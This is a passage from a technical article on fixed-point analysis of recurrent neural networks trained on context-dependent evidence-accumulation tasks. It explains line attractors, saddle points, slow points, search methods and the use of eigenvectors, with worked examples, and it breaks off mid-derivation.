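# Fixed-point analysis of recurrent networks trained on evidence-accumulation tasks

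## Evidence accumulation tasks and recurrent networks as dynamical systems

Fixed-point analysis is a method for working out how a trained recurrent neural network performs a task. A recurrent network is an artificial neural network whose units send signals back to one another, so its activity depends on its earlier activity as well as its present input. The method treats the network as a dynamical system. It finds the patterns at which the network's activity stops changing, or nearly stops, and uses the simple linear behaviour around those patterns to explain how the network processes its inputs. *Opening the Black Box* (Sussillo and Barak, 2013) describes the method for trained networks in general. *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (Mante, Sussillo and colleagues, 2013) applies it to a network that had learned to make decisions from noisy evidence,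 and compares that network with recordings from monkeys doing a similar task.

### The random-dot task

In the random-dot discrimination task, a subject watches a patch of dots, some of which move together to the left or right while the rest move at random. The subject reports the common direction, usually with a quick eye movement (a saccade) to one of two targets. The coherence of the stimulus is the percentage of dots that move together, with a sign to show their direction. For example, +50% might stand for strong rightward motion and −5% for leftward motion so weak that a practised observer often gets it wrong. At 0% there is no correct answer.

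In the context-dependent version of the task, each display has a prevailing direction of motion and a prevailing colour, red or green, and a cue specifies which of the two should determine the choice. In Mante and colleagues' experiment, the cue was the shape and colour of the fixation point, where the monkey held its gaze. The dots stayed on for 750 ms. After a delay of 0.3 to 1.5 s, the fixation point vanished and the monkey looked at one of the targets. For one of the animals, motion coherence averaged 5, 15 or 50% in either direction, and colour coherence averaged 6, 18 or 50% towards either colour. This gives 36 pairings of motion with colour, and in half of them the two features indicate opposite targets. On those trials the correct response to the same dots depends on the cue, so no fixed reaction to the stimulus can solve the task. The monkeys largely succeeded, with choices that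 depended strongly on the relevant feature and only weakly on the other.

### Accumulation as a running sum

Noise makes a single brief look at a weak motion stimulus unreliable, but adding up many looks improves accuracy. Suppose each moment of viewing yields an independent sample from a normal distribution with mean 0.2 and standard deviation 1, where a positive mean corresponds to rightward motion. One sample has the correct sign only 58% of the time. The mean of a sum of n samples grows in proportion to n, but the standard deviation grows only as the square root of n, so the sum has the correct sign 84% of the time with 25 samples and 98% with 100.

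A short trial might run as follows.

| Sample | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | +0.5 | −0.9 | +1.2 | +0.3 | −0.4 | +1.6 | −0.7 | +0.8 |
| Running sum | +0.5 | −0.4 | +0.8 | +1.1 | +0.7 | +2.3 | +1.6 | +2.4 |

An observer who stopped after two samples would wrongly answer "left", while one who waited for all eight would answer "right". A third observer commits as soon as the running sum reaches a preset level, called the decision bound. With bounds at +2 and −2, this observer chooses "right" at the sixth sample and ignores the last two. A higher bound makes decisions more accurate but slower.

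The role of bounds is clearest when subjects may answer whenever they are ready, because the time at which accumulated evidence crosses a bound then predicts the reaction time. *The Effects of Evidence Bounds on Decision-Making* distinguishes these free-response tasks from tasks where the experimenter sets the response time. The context-dependent task is of the second type, but a bound can operate there too. If it does, the subject commits to a choice partway through the stimulus, and later evidence has no effect.

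In *Temporal integration is a robust feature of perceptual decisions*, Hyafil, de la Rocha and colleagues (2023) argue from work on humans, rats and macaques that real observers add up evidence rather than wait for one telling glimpse.

### The network and what training leaves open

The networks in this literature are mostly variants of one equation, which Sussillo and Barak write as

dx/dt = −x + J h(x) + B u

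with a linear readout

z = w · h(x).

Here x is a vector holding the activations of the N units. The term −x is a leak, which makes a unit's activation decay towards zero without input. The nonlinear function h turns each activation into an output, often called a firing rate. Sussillo and Barak use tanh, which flattens out at +1 and −1. The N × N matrix J holds the recurrent weights, and its entry J_ij is the strength of the connection from unit j to unit i. The vector u holds the external inputs, and the matrix B holds the weights from those inputs to the units. The readout z is the sum of all the firing rates, weighted by w.

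This equation expresses time in multiples of a unit's decay time. Song, Yang and Wang (2016), in *Training Excitatory-Inhibitory Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks*, write the decay time explicitly as τ, add noise to every unit, and use a function h that leaves positive activations unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. A computer simulates the equation in small time steps of length Δt, and each new state is mostly the old state plus a fraction Δt/τ of the new drive. When that fraction is 1, the update rule is that of an ordinary recurrent network in machine learning.

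For the context-dependent task, Mante and colleagues gave the network four inputs. Two carry evidence, one for motion and one for colour. At each time step, their values come from two normal distributions whose means are the strengths of motion and colour on that trial. The other two inputs carry the context cue and stay constant throughout the stimulus. One is 1 and the other 0 in the motion context, and these values are swapped in the colour context. The target output at the end of the stimulus is +1 if the relevant evidence pointed to choice 1 and −1 if it pointed to choice 2.

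Training starts from random weights. A program runs the network through many trials, measures the gap between readout and target, and makes small adjustments to the weights in J, B and w to shrink it. Many versions also adjust a constant bias for each unit, or the initial state of each trial. Backpropagation, the usual algorithm, finds the direction of each adjustment by tracing the error backwards through the trial's time steps.

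The error depends only on z at the last moment. It has no term for a running sum, a bound, or how a cue should exclude irrelevant evidence. Nevertheless, when Mante and colleagues tested their trained network on 14,400 simulated trials, its readout was close to a bounded sum of the relevant input, and the irrelevant input had no effect on it. Judged by its output, the network had learned to accumulate evidence, but many different internal arrangements could produce that output. Song and colleagues stress that networks with equal performance can differ substantially in their connections and dynamics, and that which one emerges depends strongly on the constraints and penalties the modeller imposes during training. The weights can be inspected, but a table of many thousands of numbers does not explain how the network works.

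### States, fixed points and eigenvectors

The N activations at one moment are the coordinates of a point, called the network's state, in an N-dimensional state space. During a trial, the state traces a curve called a trajectory. When the inputs are held constant, the right-hand side of the network equation is a function F(x) that assigns a velocity to every state x.

A fixed point is a state x* at which that velocity is zero, F(x*) = 0. A network placed exactly there stays there as long as the inputs stay the same, since changing the inputs changes F. Mante and colleagues computed fixed points with the evidence inputs off and the context cue on, so they obtained one set for each context.

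A fixed point's stability determines whether nearby states return to it or move away. The tutorial *Linear Analysis of RNN Dynamics* (Pollock, 2020) uses the one-dimensional system dx/dt = sin x, whose fixed points include 0 and π. The velocity is positive slightly below π and negative slightly above it, so the state returns from either side, and π is a stable fixed point, or attractor. At 0 the signs are reversed, so even a tiny displacement moves the state away. Stability depends on a, the slope of F at the fixed point. A small displacement δ obeys dδ/dt ≈ aδ and therefore changes as e^(at), shrinking if a is negative and growing if a is positive. This approximation, called linearisation, holds only close to the fixed point.

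In a network of N units, the slope becomes a matrix, the Jacobian, whose entry in row i and column j measures how much a small change in unit j alters the velocity of unit i. For the equation above, that entry is J_ij h′(x_j), with an extra −1 on the diagonal from the leak. The factor h′(x_j) is the sensitivity of unit j at its current activation, which is small when the unit is near its ceiling. The Jacobian therefore varies across state space even though the weights J stay the same. The context cue is a constant input that can change the local dynamics by moving the network to a region where different units are sensitive.

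A displacement along a right eigenvector of the Jacobian keeps its direction and grows or shrinks at a rate given by the corresponding eigenvalue λ. Each of these independent patterns is called a mode. A mode decays if λ is negative, grows if λ is positive, and barely changes if λ is near zero. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs and produce rotation.

Sussillo and Barak give a two-variable example that already looks like a decision:

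dx₁/dt = (1 − x₁²) x₂  and  dx₂/dt = x₁/2 − x₂.

The system has attractors at (1, ½) and (−1, −½), where both eigenvalues are −1. It has a third fixed point at the origin, which is a saddle point because its eigenvalues, about −1.37 and +0.37, have opposite signs. States near the origin move toward it along one direction and away from it along the other. Which attractor they reach depends on which side of the incoming direction they start on.

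Left eigenvectors are less intuitive than right eigenvectors, but they matter at least as much for this subject. A mode's right eigenvector gives the direction in which the mode moves the state. The dot product of a push with the matching left eigenvector gives the amount of the push that goes into that mode. The two eigenvectors coincide if the Jacobian is symmetric, but training seldom produces a symmetric Jacobian. For example, the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (0, −1) has a mode with eigenvalue 0 whose right eigenvector is (1, 0), so a state can rest anywhere along the first axis. The left eigenvector of the same mode is (1, 1). A push of (0, 1) from the origin is at right angles to the first axis, yet it moves the state along that axis as it decays, and the state comes to rest at (1, 0). After a push of (1, −1), which has a clear component along the axis, the state returns to the origin.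 The dot products of these pushes with (1, 1) are 1 and 0, which correctly predict where the state comes to rest along the axis. Projecting the pushes onto the axis itself would give 0 and 1, which is wrong in both cases.

### How long a mode remembers

A mode's eigenvalue λ determines how long a displacement along it lasts. When λ is real and negative, the displacement decays as e^(λt), with a time constant of −1/λ, the time it takes to fall to about 37% of its initial size. Suppose a network stores its running sum of evidence as displacement along one mode. If the time constant is 10 s, evidence from the start of a 750 ms stimulus still has e^(−0.075), or about 93%, of its effect at the end. With a time constant of 0.75 s, about 37% remains. With 100 ms, less than 0.1% remains, and the choice would depend mostly on evidence from the end of the stimulus.

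The difference between 93% and 37% barely shows in behaviour. If the noise is equal and independent from sample to sample, an observer who would be right 84% of the time with a perfect sum would still be right 83% of the time with a time constant of 0.75 s, because the leak discards old noise along with old evidence. Accuracy on short trials is therefore a poor guide to whether a network retains evidence almost perfectly or loses more than half of the earliest evidence, which is one good reason to examine the eigenvalues.

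### Integrators and attractors built by hand

Khona and Fiete (2022), in *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*, review the mechanisms that let simple units with short time constants jointly hold information for much longer than any of them could alone. Theorists had worked out several of these mechanisms before anyone trained networks on the context-dependent task.

*How the brain keeps the eyes still* (Seung, 1996) is about the memory of horizontal eye position, which a network in the brainstem and cerebellum appears to hold as persistent activity. Seung proposed that the persistent patterns form a line attractor, an attractive line of fixed points. Activity converges to the line but can rest anywhere along it, so position on the line can store a continuous quantity. In Seung's account, learning has to tune positive feedback precisely. For example, if a single unit has a time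 constant of 100 ms by itself and feeds back onto itself with strength g, its time constant becomes 100 ms divided by (1 − g). This is 10 s at g = 0.99 and 5 s at g = 0.98, while at g = 1.01 the activity grows without any input.

Wang (2002), in *Probabilistic Decision Making by Slow Reverberation in Cortical Circuits*, modelled the plain random-dot task with spiking neurons. Two groups of excitatory cells, one for each direction, sustain their own activity and suppress each other through shared inhibitory cells. This produces two attractors, in each of which one group fires at about 20 Hz and the other at about 3 Hz. At zero coherence, the two rates first wander together, then diverge as the network settles into one of the attractors. Over 1,000 trials, it reached each attractor about equally often. When the inputs differ, the time integral of the difference biases the outcome. Wong and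 Wang (2006), in *A Recurrent Network Mechanism of Time Integration in Perceptual Decisions*, reduced this model to two variables and traced the decision to a saddle point between the attractors. You and Wang (2013), in *Dynamics of Multiple-Choice Decision Making*, attribute the dependence of reaction time on coherence to the local dynamics around that saddle.

In both designs, the theorist built in the mechanism and so knew it beforehand. The two mechanisms differ in that a line attractor stores graded evidence and can keep it after the stimulus ends, whereas a saddle amplifies small differences and pushes the state towards a decision. Neither design includes a cue that switches which evidence is relevant. How brains make this switch is unsettled. *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* lists studies for and against the idea that irrelevant evidence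 is blocked before it reaches decision-making regions.

### Decision policy and momentary state

The mechanism of a trained network has to be discovered, and its decision policy is easy to confuse with its momentary state. The decision policy is the rule that maps evidence and context to a choice across trials, such as "in the motion context, choose according to the sign of the summed motion evidence". The momentary state is the pattern of activation at one instant, including the evidence accumulated so far on that trial. Two trials in the motion context, one with dots drifting left and one with dots drifting right, share a policy but soon differ in state. Two trials with different cues may also pass through very similar states but have different velocities there, because the velocity at each state depends on the cue.

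Fixed-point analysis is used to identify which learned structure turns evidence into a choice, and what in that structure stays the same from one trial to the next. The weights do not change after training, so everything that lasts across trials is trivially contained in them, but they also produce every passing fluctuation and so reveal little about the policy on their own. The analysis therefore describes the network at a level between weights and activity, as an arrangement of fixed points, slow directions and left eigenvectors through which each trial's activity evolves.

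## Finding fixed points and slow points in a trained network

Running a network with its inputs held constant finds attractors, because the state settles into one. Running the dynamics backwards finds repellers, the fixed points that push the state away in every direction. As Sussillo and Barak point out, neither method finds saddle points. Reversing time flips the sign of every eigenvalue, but a saddle still has both stable and unstable directions, so the state leaves it exponentially fast whether time runs forwards or backwards. At the saddle in their two-variable example, where the growth rate is 0.37, a displacement of one millionth along the outgoing direction grows to size 1 in about 38 time units. Trajectories leading to the two choices can separate at a saddle, so a method that misses saddles may miss the point where the decision is made.

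### Minimising the speed

Sussillo and Barak search instead for states at which the network would move slowly. They define

q(x) = ½ |F(x)|²,

which is half the squared length of the velocity F(x), the same formula as the kinetic energy of an object of unit mass. This single number is never negative, and it is zero only at a fixed point. An optimisation program can start from any state and adjust x until q is as small as it can make it. The weights do not change during the search, and x does not follow the network's own dynamics. It takes whatever path lowers q.

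This is why the search can reach saddles. At a small displacement δ from a fixed point x*, the velocity is approximately F′(x*)δ, where F′ is the Jacobian, and q is approximately ½|F′(x*)δ|². Squaring removes the sign, so q rises along both the growing and decaying directions of a saddle, making the saddle a local minimum of q.

The two-variable example is small enough to follow by hand. The velocities of x₁ and x₂ are (1 − x₁²)x₂ and x₁/2 − x₂, so

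q = ½ [(1 − x₁²)² x₂² + (x₁/2 − x₂)²].

This q is zero at the saddle (0, 0) and at the attractors (1, ½) and (−1, −½). The Jacobian at the saddle has rows (0, 1) and (½, −1), so its eigenvalues solve λ² + λ − ½ = 0 and are about 0.37 and −1.37. Sussillo and Barak started several minimisations from trajectories that passed near where they suspected a saddle, and two of the minimisations ended on it.

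To go downhill efficiently, an optimiser needs the slope of q and preferably its curvature too. The slope, or gradient, is F′(x)ᵀF(x), where ᵀ marks the transpose of a matrix. The curvature is a matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian, with two parts:

F′(x)ᵀF′(x) + Σₖ Fₖ(x) ∇²Fₖ(x).

Computing the second part of the Hessian requires the second derivatives of every unit's velocity. The Gauss-Newton approximation drops this part and keeps the first, which the program can compute from the Jacobian alone. Each dropped term contains a velocity Fₖ as a factor, so the error goes to zero as the search approaches a fixed point. The step δ then solves F′ᵀF′δ = −F′ᵀF.

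At the starting state (0.2, 0.1), the velocity is (0.096, 0) and q is 0.0046. If the system runs from there, it moves away from the origin and settles at the attractor at (1, ½). If the search starts there instead, one full Gauss-Newton step takes x to about (−0.018, −0.009), slightly past the saddle at the origin, and a second brings it within 0.00002 of the saddle. From (0.8, 0.4), the search moves to (1.11, 0.56), then (1.02, 0.51), and converges on the attractor. The method needs many starting states because where a search ends depends on where it starts.

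### Ghosts and slow points

Minimising q can also end at a state where q is not zero. The gradient F′ᵀF vanishes when the velocity F is zero, when the Jacobian F′ is entirely zero, or when the transposed Jacobian maps a nonzero velocity to zero. In a large network, every entry of the Jacobian is very unlikely to vanish at once, so Sussillo and Barak expect the last case to account for most local minima.

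Their second example has an adjustable constant a:

dx₁/dt = x₂ − (x₁² + ¼ + a)  and  dx₂/dt = x₁ − x₂.

At a fixed point, x₁ and x₂ are equal and (x₁ − ½)² = −a. When a = −0.3, there are two fixed points. The one near (1.05, 1.05) is stable, with eigenvalues of about −0.41 and −2.69, and the one near (−0.05, −0.05) is a saddle, with eigenvalues of about 0.69 and −1.59. As a rises, the two points approach each other, merge at a = 0, and then disappear. This is called a saddle-node bifurcation.

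With a = 0.3 the system has no fixed point, but q still has a local minimum at (0.5, 0.65), where the velocity is (−0.15, −0.15) and q is 0.0225. Sussillo and Barak call such a point a ghost of a fixed point. Its Jacobian has rows (−1, 1) and (1, −1), with eigenvalue 0 along the direction (1, 1) and −2 along (1, −1). (The paper mistakenly gives the second eigenvalue as −√2, but the matrix maps (1, −1) to −2 times itself.) Nearby trajectories therefore converge quickly onto the diagonal through the ghost and drift slowly along it, even though there is no fixed point.

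For small positive a, passing the ghost takes roughly 2π/√a time units, which is about 63 at a = 0.01 and 630 at a = 0.0001. In a trial of 75 time units, a network passing the ghost at a = 0.0001 would appear to have stopped.

The Gauss-Newton approximation gives an optimiser poorer guidance near a ghost than near a fixed point. At this ghost, F′ᵀF′ has no curvature along the diagonal, and the point is a true minimum only because of the term the approximation drops.

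A slow point need not be a minimum of any kind. It is any state where q is small enough for the purpose at hand. To linearise around it, the analyst keeps the leftover velocity as a constant:

dδ/dt ≈ F′(xₛ)δ + F(xₛ).

Sussillo and Barak give two conditions for the linear approximation to be useful. The linear term F′δ must be larger than both the constant F(xₛ) and the quadratic term that the approximation omits. At a fixed point, the first condition holds for arbitrarily small displacements, provided the Jacobian does not map them to zero. At a slow point, it holds only beyond some minimum distance, so the useful region is shaped like a ring. For the ghost above, displacements along (1, −1) satisfy both conditions when their length is between about 0.11 and 4. Along (1, 1), the linear term is zero and the drift comes from the constant. Sussillo and Barak found the constant negligible in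 the networks they trained, though researchers disagree about how far slow points can be treated like fixed points.

### The search, step by step

For a trained network the procedure runs as follows.

1. Run the network on typical trials, record its states, and draw a random sample of them as starting points.
2. Choose constant values for all the inputs.
3. Minimise q from each starting point, changing only x.
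4. Accept the result if q is below a chosen tolerance. Otherwise set it aside as a possible ghost, or discard it and start again elsewhere.
5. Merge results that lie closer together than some small distance, since separate searches often reach the same point.
6. Compute the Jacobian at each remaining point, with its eigenvalues and its right and left eigenvectors, including the selection vector, the left eigenvector of the slowest mode.

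Sussillo and Barak used a general-purpose optimiser in Matlab and supplied it with q, the gradient and the Gauss-Newton matrix. In 2018, Golub and Sussillo published a ready-made version as a toolbox for TensorFlow, a library for training neural networks. The toolbox also supports PyTorch, a similar library, according to its entry in the software index Ecosyste.ms, *FixedPointFinder*. The fixed-point finder in the CANNs package, which works on networks written in the BrainPy library, has default tolerances of 10⁻¹² on q and 10⁻²⁰ on its change between iterations, with a limit of 5,000 iterations. Defaults like these affect which points the analysis reports, which is easy to overlook.

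### A network with three memory bits

Sussillo and Barak demonstrated the method on a network of 1,000 units that stores three bits. Each of three inputs is usually zero but occasionally sends a brief pulse of +1 or −1. Each input has a matching output, which must take the sign of that input's latest pulse, hold that value until the next one, and ignore the other two inputs. The network therefore needs eight distinct memories. Training changed only the output weights, but the outputs fed back into the network, so training also changed its recurrent dynamics.

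They ran the network through every possible transition between memories and started the search from 600 states picked at random from those trajectories. The transitions matter because a network at rest spends its time near attractors, so a search started only from resting states would be unlikely to end anywhere else. In a network that accumulates evidence, trials with coherence near zero would probably serve the same purpose, since their states stay between the two choices.

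The 600 searches ended at 26 distinct fixed points.

| Number of points | Unstable directions | Apparent role |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | the eight stored memories |
| 16 | 1 | saddles between memories |
| 2 | 4 | none that Sussillo and Barak could identify |

A saddle with one unstable direction and 999 stable ones draws in states from a large region and sends them out along a single line, towards one memory or the other. To test whether the network used these saddles, Sussillo and Barak took one transition, which flips the first bit from −1 to +1, and varied the height of the input pulse from 0 to 1 in small steps. As the pulse grew, the trajectory came closer to the saddle and then crossed over to the new memory. This is much better evidence than the saddle's position alone, because a search can establish that a fixed point exists, but connecting it with the computation requires an experiment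 on the network's trajectories.

This arrangement arose through training, and it has more fixed points than a designed one would. Only 12 pairs of memories differ by a single bit, but there are 16 saddles with one unstable direction, and some pairs of memories have more than one saddle between them. The two points with four unstable directions, which send nearby states to three different memories, may be by-products of training. A list of fixed points can therefore include some that the task doesn't require.

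### Which inputs to hold constant

Sussillo and Barak searched the memory network with its inputs at zero, because it received only brief pulses and they wanted to know how it behaved between them. Zero input would have been wrong for another of their networks, which had 200 units and produced a sine wave at one of 51 frequencies, set by the level of a constant input. They searched this network separately at each input level and found that every oscillation had a fixed point in its middle, which existed only with the matching input.

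The constant a in the ghost example behaves the same way. It enters the first equation as a constant term, −a, so the system has a stable point and a saddle when a = −0.3 and neither when a = 0.3. It therefore makes little sense to speak of "the network's fixed points" without saying which inputs were on.

The same reasoning supports Mante and colleagues' choice to search with the cue on and the evidence off. The fixed points then show where the network can hold the evidence it has already accumulated. A search with steady rightward motion switched on would instead show where the state would end up if that motion continued indefinitely. A search with the cue off would describe the network in a condition that never occurs during the stimulus. Pooling the two contexts is no better, because a state that is fixed under one cue may be moving under the other.

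### How still is still enough

A tolerance on q is easier to judge as a distance. The speed at a point is √(2q), so over a time T the state drifts by about T√(2q), as long as the speed stays roughly constant. If each unit has a decay time of 10 ms, a 750 ms stimulus lasts 75 decay times, so T = 75. The drift over the stimulus is then about 1.1 at q = 10⁻⁴ and about 0.001 at q = 10⁻¹⁰. Whether 1.1 is large depends on the distance between the network states that represent the two choices. If that distance is 20, the point might still count as slow, but if it is 2, the drift would cover about half of it.

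Sussillo and Barak set the tolerance at 10⁻³⁰ for the memory network, whose attractors are separate points. For a network trained to average its last two inputs, they collected slow points at cut-offs from 10⁻¹⁹ to 10⁻⁴, because that network stored its values on a nearly flat sheet of slow states. Even with an optimiser tolerance of 10⁻²⁷, two of its points reached only about 10⁻²¹, and they could not be certain whether these were fixed points or ghosts. The difference had no practical effect on the time scale of the task.

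A very strict tolerance can hide the structure that matters most in an accumulation task. Training tends to produce a line along which the state moves slowly, perhaps with a few exact fixed points on it, and seldom produces a perfect line of fixed points. A strict search returns only the exact fixed points. With a loose tolerance, a search that stops as soon as q falls below the cut-off may accept states well short of any minimum, at places that depend on where the search began. Merging duplicates adds another arbitrary choice, since the number of separate points found along a continuous line depends on the number of starts and the merging distance as much as on the network. Repeating the search at several tolerances shows which features do not depend on the tolerance.

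### Points the network never visits

A search may also end far from any state the network occupies during the task. Starting from recorded trajectories makes this less likely but does not rule it out, because the optimiser can move far from its starting point. For the four slowest sine waves, Sussillo and Barak found two fixed points, one in the middle of the oscillation and one outside it. They analysed the central one because it matched the pattern in the other 47 cases.

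Distance alone is not enough reason to discard a point, though. The central points also lay well away from the trajectories that circled them, but each had a pair of unstable modes whose predicted rate of rotation closely matched the frequency the network produced. Sussillo and Barak checked that the linear approximation still held at that distance, and found that the linear term was at least twice the size of the quadratic term along all 51 trajectories. Such a check is a better guide than a fixed limit on distance. Even with a complete list of points, the analyst must still choose which one to linearise around for a given stretch of activity, and Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021) count that choice among the significant challenges of the method.

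### Networks that run in discrete steps

Many trained networks update their state in discrete steps, hₜ₊₁ = G(hₜ), and have no continuous velocity. A fixed point then satisfies G(h) = h, and the search minimises q = ½|G(h) − h|². The method is otherwise the same as in continuous time, but the eigenvalues are interpreted differently.

If the update comes from the continuous equation with steps of length Δt, a mode with continuous eigenvalue λ has the discrete eigenvalue μ = 1 + (Δt/τ)λ. A mode that neither grows nor decays has λ = 0 and therefore μ = 1. Modes decay if |μ| is below 1 and grow if it is above 1. With Δt/τ = 0.2, the saddle in the first example would have discrete eigenvalues of about 1.07 and 0.73. The modes that hold the network's memory have discrete eigenvalues near 1, not near 0, because a mode with an eigenvalue near 0 almost vanishes in a single step. A real eigenvalue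 of 0.99 corresponds to a time constant of about 100 steps, or 2 s if each step is 20 ms.

The values of q also change. In one step, the state moves only Δt/τ times as far as the continuous velocity would carry it in one decay time, so the discrete q is (Δt/τ)² times the continuous q. At Δt/τ = 0.2 it is 25 times smaller, so the same tolerance in two papers may represent quite different standards.

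Abulikemu, Radmard and colleagues (2025), in *Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network*, used the method in this discrete form, with Δt/τ = 0.2. They trained 460 networks, five for each of 92 people with or without schizophrenia, and pushed each network's connections towards a pattern derived from that person's brain scans. The tasks required the network to remember two stimuli across delays and report the stronger one. For each task, they sampled 1,000 states from each of the two delays, held the input at its value during the delay, and ran gradient descent on q. They kept the 100 results with the lowest q from each delay and computed the largest eigenvalue magnitude at each.

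The resulting cut-offs averaged 1.54 × 10⁻⁶ for the first delay and 1.33 × 10⁻⁶ for the second. In continuous time the first is about 4 × 10⁻⁵, so these are slow points, as Abulikemu and colleagues say. Networks built with a wider spread between sensory and association areas had slower points (correlations of −0.48 and −0.44 between spread and mean q) and smaller largest eigenvalues (−0.42 and −0.38). Keeping the 100 points with the lowest q gives every network the same number of points, but the cut-off then differs between networks. It was lower in networks with a wider spread, so part of the difference in eigenvalues could come from comparing slower points with faster ones. Repeating the comparison with one absolute cut-off would help to separate the effect of the spread from the effect of the cut-off.

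### Missed points and other searches

Running a minimisation many times does not guarantee that it will find every fixed point. In *Identifying Fixed Points in Recurrent Neural Networks using Directional Fibers*, Katz and Reggia (2016) compared their own method with an existing solver that finds fixed points and local minima of the speed. On one network of 64 units, their method found 694 fixed points that the solver missed, and the solver found 476 that their method missed, so both lists were far from complete.

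The directional fiber method finds fixed points by following a curve through state space. The analyst picks a direction c, and the directional fiber is the set of states x at which the velocity F(x) is parallel to c, so that F(x) = αc for some number α. Every fixed point belongs to this set, with α = 0. The condition gives N equations in N + 1 unknowns, whose solutions normally form curves. A program can trace a curve by stepping along its tangent and correcting each step. Whenever α reaches zero, the program has found a fixed point.

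In the first two-variable example, with c = (1, 0), the fiber is the line x₂ = x₁/2. Along it, α equals ½x₁(1 − x₁²), which is zero at x₁ = −1, 0 and 1. A single pass along the line therefore finds both attractors and the saddle, without depending on a lucky choice of starting point. In a large network the curves are far more complicated, and following one can also miss fixed points, as the 476 missed points show.

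Katz and Reggia also replaced the usual arbitrary tolerances with calculated ones. They calculated the largest velocity that rounding errors could produce at a true fixed point, and rejected any point whose velocity exceeded it. They treated two points as duplicates only if every coordinate differed by less than 2⁻²¹ (about 5 × 10⁻⁷). The velocity test is sound for exact fixed points, but it would reject all the slow points on an imperfect line attractor.

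Networks whose units output zero for negative activations and pass positive ones through unchanged allow a more direct search. For a given pattern of on and off units, such a network is exactly linear, so solving one set of linear equations gives its fixed point. The difficulty is that M units have 2ᴹ possible patterns. *SCYFI*, an algorithm from *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training* (2023), starts with a candidate pattern, solves for the fixed point, and checks whether the signs of the solution match the pattern. If they don't, the solution is "virtual", and the algorithm tries the solution's sign pattern next.

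A network with one unit illustrates the method. Let zₜ₊₁ = 0.5zₜ − max(0, zₜ) + 1, where the unit is on when z > 0. If the unit is off, a fixed point must satisfy z = 0.5z + 1, which gives z = 2. This contradicts the assumption, because a unit at 2 is on. If the unit is on, the equation becomes z = −0.5z + 1, which gives z = ⅔, consistent with the assumption. So z = ⅔ is a fixed point, and this method finds it exactly, with no tolerance on q.

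In tests on constructed networks with one known fixed point, the number of patterns *SCYFI* had to examine depended on the eigenvalues. In reasonable cases it grew at most polynomially with the number of units, whereas the number examined in an exhaustive search grows exponentially. The algorithm also finds cycles, in which the state returns to its starting point after a fixed number of steps. According to *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training*, it is almost certain to succeed if it restarts often enough from random patterns, though no particular number of restarts proves that it has found every fixed point and cycle. The method could apply to the networks that Song and colleagues trained, which have units of this type, when their inputs are constant. It does not apply directly to networks with tanh units.

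The saddles it finds can serve as starting points for mapping the boundary between two choices. In *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs*, Eisenmann, Brändle and colleagues (2026) trace the surface of states that flow into a saddle, which separates the states that end at one attractor from those that end at another. Near the saddle, this surface is flat and spanned by the decaying eigenvectors. The program samples points on the surface, runs them backwards into the neighbouring linear regions, fits the next piece there, and repeats. This requires every state to have only one possible predecessor. Eisenmann and colleagues encourage this with a penalty during training, but an existing network may not meet the condition.

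Solving for fixed points exactly has a drawback for networks that accumulate evidence. On a perfect line attractor, the linear equations have no unique solution, and *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training* treats that case as a bifurcation or a continuous set of fixed points. On an imperfect line attractor, the equations may have a single solution on the line, or a virtual solution outside the region where they apply. The slow states that hold the running sum do not satisfy the equations, but minimising q with a suitable tolerance can still find them.

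## Reading line attractors, saddle points and selection vectors from the linearised dynamics

Mante and colleagues found many fixed points in their trained network, which lay close to a line in both contexts. The positions of these points explain how the network stores evidence, but explaining how it selects the relevant evidence also requires the eigenvectors.

### Two lines of fixed points

At each point along a line, one eigenvalue of the Jacobian was close to zero and all the others had strongly negative real parts, which correspond to fast decay. The right eigenvector of the near-zero mode pointed towards the neighbouring fixed points. A displaced state therefore returns quickly to the line but roughly keeps any displacement along it. Mante and colleagues call this an approximate line attractor. *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the curve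 is not an attractor in the strict mathematical sense, and it may be better described as a slow manifold.

Each line ends in two fixed points where every eigenvalue has a strongly negative real part. The network's output is +1 at one end and −1 at the other, so these points correspond to the two choices. Small perturbations at either end die away completely, so a little contrary evidence has no lasting effect once the state has reached an end. This would explain why the output resembles a bounded sum.

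The two line attractors run along the choice axis, the direction in which activity moves as evidence for one option builds up. They sit at different positions along a context axis, which separates activity under the two cues. Switching the cue removes one line of fixed points and creates the other, although the weights stay the same.

During the stimulus, the state moves parallel to the line attractor, at a distance proportional to the average strength of the evidence, and returns to the line when the evidence stops. Each kind of evidence pushes the state sideways with about the same strength in both contexts, because nothing filters the evidence before it enters the network. Yet only the relevant kind moves the state along the line. The lines in the two contexts have nearly the same direction, so their direction cannot explain this difference.

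*Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes the same arrangement in other networks, which were trained to output the running sum of the relevant input at every time step. In each context, activity moved along a line of approximate fixed points that covered the whole range of the trajectories. The paper also describes an alternative solution without such a line, in which the fixed points were unstable and oscillatory and the network did not use them, at least directly, to hold the sum. A line of fixed points is therefore a common solution to this task, but not the only one.

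### The lasting effect of a brief input

Take one fixed point on a line, and let δ be a small displacement from it, so that dδ/dt = F′δ, where F′ is the Jacobian. Let rᵢ and lᵢ be its right and left eigenvectors with eigenvalue λᵢ. The number lᵢ·F′rⱼ equals λⱼ(lᵢ·rⱼ) if F′ acts on rⱼ first, and λᵢ(lᵢ·rⱼ) if it acts on lᵢ first. When the two eigenvalues differ, both can be true only if lᵢ·rⱼ = 0. For matching pairs, the eigenvectors can be scaled so that lᵢ·rᵢ = 1. Provided F′ has a full set of eigenvectors, it is then a sum of separate modes,

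F′ = Σᵢ λᵢ rᵢ lᵢᵀ,

and any displacement b splits in the same way:

b = Σᵢ rᵢ (lᵢ·b).

Now suppose that a pulse of evidence, too short for the network to react while it lasts, shifts the state by b. Each part of b then grows or decays at its own rate. Write r and s for the right and left eigenvectors of the slowest mode, whose eigenvalue is λ₀. The displacement after a time t is

δ(t) = r (s·b) e^(λ₀t) + Σᵢ≥₁ rᵢ (lᵢ·b) e^(λᵢt).

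On a line attractor, λ₀ is zero and all the other terms vanish, leaving

δ(∞) = r (s·b).

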